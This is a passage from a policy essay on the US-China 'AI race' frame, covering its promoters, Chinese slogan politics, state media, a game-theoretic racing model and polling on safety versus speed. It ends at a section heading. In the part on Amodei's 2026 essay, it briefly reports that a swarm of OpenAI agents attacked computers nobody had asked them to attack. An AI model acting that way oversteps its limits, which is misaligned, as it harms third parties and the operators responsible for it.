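Advocates of AI safety pay for online videos too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That monthly budget would buy 20 videos at Build American AI's price.

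There is also evidence of Chinese campaigns. In June 2026, OpenAI said that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons against American tariffs and data centers (South China Morning Post, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres*, 2026). In September, witnesses told a congressional panel that China was using bot networks, state media and groups inside the United States to stir up opposition to AI infrastructure (IANS, *China targets US AI buildout*, 2026). OpenAI needs data centers, so it benefits if people associate opponents of data centers with China. Even if these reports are accurate, the campaigns may not have influenced a resident who objects to a data center's water use.

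### What governments and defense companies gain

Defense companies gain contracts. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country whose armed forces adopt new technology fastest wins. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive speaks in similar terms, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies might have won this work anyway, because armies also buy software because it is useful. But warnings about China help generals justify the purchases to Congress.

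The race frame gives politicians a cause that both parties support, which is rare in Washington. China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret" there that people could get almost anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that competition with China had become essentially the only effective way to win both parties' support for funding big projects, and gave climate investment as another example. If so, even someone who has no strong feelings about China and only wants the government to pay for power lines has a reason to mention China.

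People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Several officials who designed the Biden administration's chip controls had instead worked together at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. These ties may help explain why each administration found some versions of the race frame more convincing than others.

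### Slogan politics in China

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that China's 2017 AI plan worked more like a slogan than a command. Many Americans took it as an order from the top that the whole country would obey. In Zeng's account of "slogan politics", power is divided between Beijing and the provinces. Beijing announces a goal in vague terms because it needs the provinces to adapt the goal to local conditions. The provinces are responsible for their own economic growth and compete for money, companies and skilled workers, so they repeat the slogan enthusiastically and use it to get support for things they already wanted to do.

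The dates support this. Fourteen provinces had announced 20 AI plans in the two years before the national plan, and Zeng thinks some then relabeled their old plans as a response to Beijing. The targets also show provinces competing rather than coordinating. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, but eleven provinces set targets totaling 344 billion. One estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion in 2019.

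Companies joined in. Zeng cites a 2018 report in which Deloitte said that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain subsidies. The range is so wide that the figure is clearly a guess, but companies did have that incentive. Meanwhile, four central agencies fought over who would run AI policy. The plan put its coordinating office in the Ministry of Science and Technology, and one commentator Zeng cites saw the plan as the ministry's attempt to assert power over high technology.

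Chinese provincial officials can add "AI" to a proposal to get money for it, much as lobbyists in Washington can add "China". Foreign observers may see both habits as signs of national determination.

A slogan can still change what people do. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, describes the 2030 goal as a signal that Beijing would reward officials who promoted AI, and reports that officials responded by buying AI products and subsidizing AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the plan a "catalyzing force" that also drew in private investment. Cheng (2025) found that local governments use financial support to bring AI companies into line with the central government's aims, so Beijing has more influence than a slogan alone would give it.

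Zeng was probably right about how the plan worked, but too dismissive of what it could achieve. The article said that foreign analysts vastly exaggerated China's progress in AI, but six years later Chinese models are only months behind American ones. A wasteful plan can still succeed if enough companies compete. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that Chinese skeptics still complain about the waste.

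### Chinese state media and the word "race"

Chinese state media often present the AI race as an American invention. After describing the influencer campaign, People's Daily Online attacked American "threat inflation", which it said served American industry and could hinder cooperation on AI risks. In September 2026, the state magazine Beijing Review published a more careful version of this argument, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026). Paraná accepted that the rivalry was real but said the language of a race was "not politically neutral", because American companies use it to argue for data centers and light regulation. Paraná added that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other get ahead, speeding up becomes the rational choice for both.

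State media also celebrate when China gains on the United States, and they don't always reject the word "race". In July 2026 a commentary in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by People's Daily, said that Chinese models were "going toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and that American panic "makes sense". Asia Times (2026) quotes it as saying that "the AI race between the US and China" was moving to new fronts.

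These two messages are more compatible than they seem, because a reader who accepts both will conclude that China is winning a race it never wanted. Rejecting the idea of a race makes the United States look like the aggressor, which helps China with foreign governments that don't want to choose a side. Celebrating China's advances encourages pride at home.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in which Chinese state-aligned media consistently expressed national pride and optimism about AI and hardly mentioned risk. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared 8,924 news articles about AI from several regions. The odds that an article warned about AI were about 54% lower in two newspapers based in China than in North American ones, and 35% lower after adjusting for how positive each article was. Both of the China-based newspapers publish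 in English, and one is the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, so the result may not hold for what most Chinese people read.

The Global Times commentary shows that the weaker idea of a race has promoters in China too. But it was about competing models and influence over rules, not superintelligence, so it doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West.

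### Whether the promoters believe it

People who profit from talk of an AI race may still believe in it, and they may be right. A doctor who earns money from an operation, for example, may sincerely recommend it to a patient who needs it. If someone gains from a claim, that is a good reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is insincere or false.

Anyone can be accused of holding a view out of self-interest. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, and cited the gap between Chinese and American opinion as evidence (Fortune (2025)). But Western Europeans are nearly as doubtful about AI as Americans, and an American foundation's spending can hardly explain that. Transformer, which criticizes the companies' motives, discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient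 Giving.

Changes in a speaker's message are better evidence of insincerity, especially if the facts about China stayed the same. In 2016 Zuckerberg was courting the Chinese government and went jogging through Tiananmen Square. Two years later, when the Senate was considering new rules for Facebook, he warned about Chinese competitors. The possible rules gave him a motive to give that warning, but China had also published its AI plan in the meantime, which gave him a new reason to worry.

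Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a similar case. In May 2023 he suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. In May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Werner describes a broader change among AI companies, from talk of benefits for all humanity to talk of national rivalry. But Werner also finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Altman and Amodei that the winner in AI takes everything. The two men may have held this view for years and mentioned it in public only once it became useful.

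Private statements can help show whether officials believe in the race, since people have less reason to perform in private. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials had spoken publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but that every background conversation with them came back to beating China. This suggests that they believed in the race more than they admitted, but it isn't conclusive, because officials who talk to reporters on background still expect to influence the coverage.

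The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman privately told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This account shows that Altman was making the argument long before the recent fights over regulation, but it doesn't show that he believed it.

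The best evidence of belief would be statements or decisions that go against the speaker's own interests. A company that feared a Chinese victory should sometimes reach conclusions it dislikes, such as that the government should force it to pay for much stronger protection against the theft of its models. OpenAI's 2025 comments are weak evidence because the company cited competition with China in support of every request. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slowdown is stronger evidence, since a slowdown would restrict his own company, though the chip controls he called for would hurt its competitors. Internal emails and board papers would be more useful than either example, and a lawsuit or a congressional investigation could make some of them public.

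The fact that some companies profit from describing a race doesn't show whether there is one. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Chinese state now regards general AI as both attainable and necessary, and cites the head of Alibaba, who called artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal". If that is right, American companies that say so are correct, even though they profit from saying it. Zuckerberg had an obvious motive for warning against restrictions in 2018, but Chinese companies have since overtaken Meta in open-weight models, where it used to lead. They did so even though Washington had imposed few of those restrictions, so he predicted the competition more accurately than its cause.

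## How the frames could weaken cooperation on AI safety

Talk of an AI race could make AI more dangerous even if all its promoters are sincere. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict would rise. They also looked for other descriptions that might encourage countries to collaborate.

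More accurate language could help to prevent an AI race if talk of a race is what leads governments to start one, but it won't change what companies gain by coming first if they are already racing. It is hard to tell which is happening because, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged, the talk also reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

### From words to weaker safety

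The argument that the frames reduce cooperation is a chain of cause and effect:

1. Leaders and the public hear that AI is a contest with one winner. They trust the other country less and think that losing would cost them more.
2. Leaders therefore spend less effort on safety, loosen the rules for their own companies and avoid limits that would bind both countries.
3. The rival's leaders take this as hostility and do the same, which seems to confirm that there was a race all along.

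The belief that countries are in an AI race can be self-fulfilling. The think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger for any country was that this perception would make every country rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. The civilization frame could add to this pressure, since a country has more to fear from losing if it expects to lose its values as well as its markets.

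The chain could also break at any point. People may ignore the talk, a frightened government may spend more on safety, and a rival may care only about what the other country does. Researchers have tested parts of the chain in experiments, and a mathematical model supports the step in which greater harm from losing leads to less safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

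A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If there are n teams with enmity e, and their abilities vary between 0 and μ, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. More enmity or more teams therefore means less safety.

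The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas produce for two teams when μ is 1. At this value, the largest possible gap in ability counts as much as the gap between complete safety and none.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own ability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity makes the race safer in every row. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. This complicates safety cooperation, because shared testing and incident warnings reveal something about each side's ability to the other. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hinder the trust the teams need to reach an agreement.

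### A worked example

A simpler version with made-up numbers shows how enmity can change a decision. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory are equally able and both have a safety level of 0.9, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If the American laboratory cuts its safety level to 0.7 while the Chinese one stays at 0.9, the American laboratory's chance rises to 0.7.

The expected value of each choice for the American laboratory is the value of its own safe victory plus the value of a safe Chinese one, each multiplied by its probability:

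- Keep safety at 0.9: (0.5 × 0.9 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e)) = 0.9 − 0.45e
- Cut safety to 0.7: (0.7 × 0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e)) = 0.76 − 0.27e

Cutting is the better choice only if the enmity, e, is above about 0.78, because 0.18e must be greater than 0.14. When e is 0.5, caution is worth 0.675 and cutting 0.625. When e is 0.9, caution is worth 0.495 and cutting 0.517. The technology is the same in both cases, but in the second the laboratory chooses cutting, which raises the probability of disaster from 10% to 24%. A speech or a news story that moved e from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore change the decision.

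The laboratory's beliefs about its rival also matter. If the Chinese laboratory has already cut its safety to 0.7, the American one has only a 0.3 chance of winning if it stays at 0.9. Staying at 0.9 is then worth 0.76 − 0.49e, and matching the cut is worth 0.7 − 0.35e, so matching is better once e exceeds about 0.43. If enmity is between 0.43 and 0.78, each laboratory will therefore be as careful as it expects the other to be. In this range, the race frame could do harm without making anyone more hostile, if it led each side to believe that the other had already cut its safety.

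Above 0.78, each laboratory cuts safety whatever the other does, and the probability of disaster rises to 30%. Both would have preferred that neither cut, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du use the same term for the US and Chinese governments' situation in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears falling further behind.

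### What the model leaves out

The example depends heavily on how much speed a laboratory gains by cutting safety. If the cut raised its chance of winning only to 0.6, the laboratory would not benefit at any enmity up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the race is safer when ability matters more than risk-taking.

Their model also gives all teams the same level of enmity, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested adding a government regulator. One also argued that developers have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all. Customers won't pay for an AI agent that deletes their files, for instance, so this kind of safety work doesn't slow a company down.

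The largest gap in this argument is that the model takes enmity as given. It shows what happens when enmity rises, but not that talk of a race makes it rise. A leader may fear losing simply because of what AI can do. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, each as good as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. Anyone who believes this will think that coming second would be very damaging, whether or not they are nationalist.

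### Loosening the rules at home

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes how the race frame weakens domestic rules, which governments can drop without talking to other countries. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His main American example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

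Abiri doesn't dispute the description of AI as a race. He asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win, and identifies three assumptions behind the idea:

- A lead lasts. Abiri replies that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation a great deal. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.
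- Speed makes the country safer overall. He replies that deregulation leaves it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

His reply about innovation matters most for the model because it concerns how much speed a developer gains by being careless. The evidence supports a weaker claim than his. A 2017 review that he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which suggests that regulation does little harm but not that it helps. A small delay also matters more to an AI company with a three-month lead than to a carmaker, though such a short lead is also a reason not to give up much to keep it.

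The word "mutually" in Abiri's title is harder to defend. Chinese companies still work under extensive rules, although many of these protect the Party rather than the public. In the US, the race frame gives politicians an argument against regulation, but they don't always win with it. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, for example, never became law.

### One essay, two audiences

In September 2026, Amodei's essay on AI safety, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), met hostility in both Washington and Beijing. Amodei argued that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time to make them safe.

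Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad.

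*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the controls. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He thought Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. In the worked example's terms, he believed that the rival was careless and that its victory would be terrible even if its AI were safe. In the model, both beliefs are reasons to cut safety. Amodei still wanted American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead.

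Some Americans and Europeans thought even this conceded too much. President Trump played down the calls for government action and said "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the Beijing newspaper Global Times concluded that Amodei's true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". It called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing Daily gave Chinese readers a similar message in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title accuses America's "tech right" of taking aim at Chinese AI. The newspaper conceded that the proposal looked like a call to end ruinous competition, a goal of the Chinese government's own economic policy, but treated this as a disguise.

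Not every hostile reading depended on the reader's nationality. The Decoder, a technology news site, had already titled its article on an earlier essay *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) blamed Anthropic's commercial interests. In the United States, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

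The reaction in Beijing fits the last step of the chain, in which a rival takes the other side's words as hostility. But Beijing had a concrete reason to object, because Amodei was asking Washington to keep China short of chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised this problem in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Softer wording would not have answered her question, and the Biden administration's mild words about its 2022 chip controls hadn't reassured Beijing either.

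Chinese commentators made any American proposal hard to accept, though. Qi quotes experts who thought Americans wanted to contain China whether they favored slowing down or refused a moratorium. The experts had some grounds for this, since both groups of Americans wanted to keep their country's lead. But someone who sees every American position as an attempt at containment cannot recognize a sincere offer.

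The exchange did not end official contact. ABC News reported that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called for more dialogue on AI three days after the essay appeared. Later that month the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he again asked for both cooperation and export controls. Hostile language evidently did not prevent steps toward sharing incident warnings, which require little of either government, but it could still be an obstacle to binding limits.

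### Whether a lead makes talks safer

Some defenders of the race frame, such as Aschenbrenner, want the United States to get well ahead before it negotiates, because a country with a large lead doesn't have to panic if the other side cheats a little. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies held accountable but also thinks staying ahead of China is important. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms.

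Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The team behind can overtake only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the lead. If it isn't desperate to win, it won't take that risk, so the leader can be careful. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

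Only the trailing team's enmity matters here, because that team has to decide whether to gamble. If the United States doubles its lead in a way that also doubles Chinese leaders' dread of an American victory, safety does not improve under the formula. Chip controls could have this effect. Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead would look to China "like a closing window", and cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma.

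A lead also makes talks safer for only one of the two countries. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to give this up in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. On this view, American power is useful for bargaining, but the United States would have to stop trying to stay ahead forever. This is a better argument for a lead than Amodei's, because China would have a reason to sign the deal.

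The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1963, when the United States was far ahead in missiles, the two countries agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They first agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal.

If an American lead helps cooperation, American officials will probably offer more when they feel far ahead and less after a strong Chinese release such as Kimi K3, and China will probably be willing to sign an agreement while it is behind. If American officials lost interest in talks whenever their lead grew, or China refused every limit that would keep it behind, that would count against the idea. A failure to agree on binding limits wouldn't show whether a lead helps, because such limits are difficult for other reasons. *The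 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, however governments talk about AGI.

### Fear as a reason to cooperate

Fear can also bring rivals together. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Zhang and Du argue that the United States can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries have an interest in containing an AI-enabled cyberattack before it spreads through widely used software.

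But the effect of fear depends on what people are afraid of. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments feared a war that would destroy them both, whereas the race frame makes people fear that the other side will win. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wants China to be "properly scared" of AI rather than of America.

The model defines enmity as the gap in value between a team's own victory and its rival's, divided by the gap between its own victory and a disaster. Suppose a government values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 80/100, or 0.8, and in the worked example a government at that level cuts safety. If it then decides that a disaster would be much worse, at −100, its enmity falls to 80/200, or 0.4. It now stays careful even if its rival doesn't, although it dislikes the rival as much as before.

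This suggests that leaders who want an agreement can describe the shared danger more vividly, without having to persuade the two countries to like each other. Agreements reached soon after an AI accident, while relations were bad, would support this view. If talks broke down each time one country announced a powerful new model, that would suggest fear of the rival was stronger than fear of the shared danger.

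### What a softer frame might hide

The last objection is that a friendlier description of the rivalry could be false. If Chinese developers really are more careless, or if the Chinese government would use superintelligence to dominate other countries, Americans should expect a Chinese victory to do them great harm. Persuading them otherwise would make cooperation easier but leave them less safe. Constructivists can't dismiss this objection, because Wendt himself warned against being naive about a state that wants to overturn the existing order.

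Critics of the race frame can still accept the dangers. Bauschard agrees that the United States needs AI for its defense and economy and shouldn't abandon it while China continues. He objects that "China has the lead" doesn't specify which capability is meant, whether that capability works outside a test, how large the lead is, or how long it will last. A warning that Chinese AI can break into American power stations faster than Americans can repair the security flaws would be just as alarming, and officials would know what to fix.

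A precise warning may be less effective politically. Washington lobbyists attach the word "China" to their proposals because it works, and a memo about patching power stations might get neither attention nor money. So a crude frame could get some protection built when an accurate one would not.

The evidence for that objection is limited, and the Biden administration's record in October 2023 shows that a government can use restrained language about AI and still act. Defenders of the objection would need cases in which officials who avoided race talk missed a Chinese threat or responded too late, while critics would need cases in which a specific warning won the same protection with less damage to cooperation. It would be a useful test if a company asked Congress for money to guard its model weights against all thieves without mentioning a race.

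## What surveys, experiments and simulations show

Some argue that race talk weakens cooperation because people who hear that AI is a contest with China will care more about winning and less about cooperating. The few researchers who have tested this, by giving people different messages and comparing their answers, found small effects on Americans. Polls are more common, but their results depend heavily on how pollsters word the choice between speed and safety.

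### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

The most careful test is a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov ran in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), who reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. What people read next depended on which of four groups they were randomly assigned to:

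- The control group (510 people) read nothing more.
- The nationalist group (505) read that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk group (493) read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they didn't understand and cause a catastrophe. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
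- The common-humanity group (492) read the same warning about catastrophe, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, with good management, a benefit to the world.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives each group's answers.

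| Message | Agreed with more military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

Of these differences from the control group, only the drop in support for military AI after the war-risk message was statistically significant. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, puts the drop at 27%, which seems to mean that the average score fell by less than 0.2 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Agreement fell by three percentage points, while disagreement rose from 14% to 20%.

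Even this effect may have been due to chance. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no effect, so either Musk was more persuasive than Hawking or the result was a false alarm. Three messages and two statements gave six comparisons. If no message had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

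The nationalist message, which is the closest to the race frame, had no measurable effect on responses to either statement. But the control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment only tested the effect of making the race sound more alarming. To test the race frame, researchers would need a group that read about Chinese AI without any mention of a race. The groups were also small enough that a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT, when few people had strong opinions about AI.

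Americans' answers to the two statements, on military strength and on cooperation, were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), which may be the experiment's most useful result. If they had seen the two as alternatives, those who supported one would have tended to oppose the other, but many apparently wanted both. On average, respondents gave the United States and China a 48% chance of being able to cooperate on making AI safe and a 40% chance on preventing abusive surveillance.

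### Later tests of the China argument

Few randomized experiments have yet tested how talk about China affects views on AI. Some pollsters have instead brought up China partway through an interview. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterward 33% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, 14 points more than before.

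That shift is much bigger than any in the 2018 experiment, but it is weaker evidence. People who hear a warning and then get the same question again can guess what the pollster is interested in. The poll's summary mentions no control group, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Two-thirds of respondents still didn't choose the fastest development.

In a survey of 1,202 people, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the argument that regulation may harm innovation (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Many respondents were receptive to it, according to the university's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But majorities of both parties still supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, as well as an international treaty banning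 lethal autonomous weapons.

Recent academic studies cover more countries, but they don't test how people respond to hearing about a rival. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China, in which people judged invented policies whose features varied at random. This design shows which policy features people like. People who thought AI was very risky were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. This might mean that warnings about AI itself change more minds than appeals to national loyalty, though a correlation can't establish that.

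*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries, including the United States, how appropriate they found specific military uses of AI, from recommending evacuation routes to identifying targets for air strikes. The answers show which uses people accept, but not whether talk of a rival would change their minds.

All these studies measured opinions within minutes of the message. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing newspaper opinion articles, and cited a 2018 experiment by Alexander Coppock and colleagues in which such articles changed readers' views for at least a month. But an opinion article makes a full argument, and the effect of a passing reference to "the AI race" may fade much faster.

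Outside experiments, people repeatedly hear talk of an AI race, along with arguments against it. This repetition could have a larger effect than any single message. It could also explain why the nationalist message did so little, if most people had already heard it and made up their minds. An experiment with one message can't distinguish a framing that doesn't influence people from one that had already influenced them before the experiment.

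### What Americans want

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but polls give very different impressions of how much they care. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. It found that 72% gave it at least a 6, and concluded that the public sees AI as a contest America must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that June and offered verbal answers instead of a numerical scale. Only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% said it mattered little or not at all.

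These results are more similar than they look, because a 6 out of 10 probably means something like "somewhat important", and 77% of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important. Views within the country also differed widely by party and age. American leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30.

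Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, three times as many as think the United States is. The United States leads on most measures of frontier models. News about DeepSeek and Kimi K3 may have contributed to the impression that China is ahead, but the impression predates both. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States.

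Americans who believe their country is behind in AI, or aren't sure, mostly don't ask for faster development, even though a team that believes it is behind has a reason to take risks in the mathematical model of an AI race. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which ranked below protecting workers, the environment and the economy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not end it.

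### How the wording changes the answers

When a poll asks people to choose between safety and another goal, the result depends on the other goal. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, didn't mention China in its question about priorities. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that did mention China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes a Change Research poll that told 2,702 registered voters that safety might cause America to lose its lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll with a similar trade-off.

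| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* (2026) | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Fox News, in Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, in Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, in Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk | Split |

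The polls had different samples and dates, so wording can't explain every difference between them. But they suggest that mentioning China matters less than saying that caution could make America fall behind. The Fox News question named China but didn't say that America would fall behind if it was careful, so voters could choose caution and still hope to win. Politico's respondents had to accept that risk if they chose caution, and they were divided even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

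The race frame may influence Americans more by persuading them that every precaution reduces America's lead than by making them dislike China, which many already do. The claim about precautions is empirical, and it is exaggerated when the delay is short compared with the lead.

Some of the polls also come from groups with a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution about AI, found in 2024 that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a cautious approach, according to Digital Watch's *US voters prefer cautious AI regulation over China race*. A coalition of musicians, actors and writers paid for the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Fox News and AP-NORC had no such stake and got broadly similar results, so the preference for caution is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

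### Caution and cooperation

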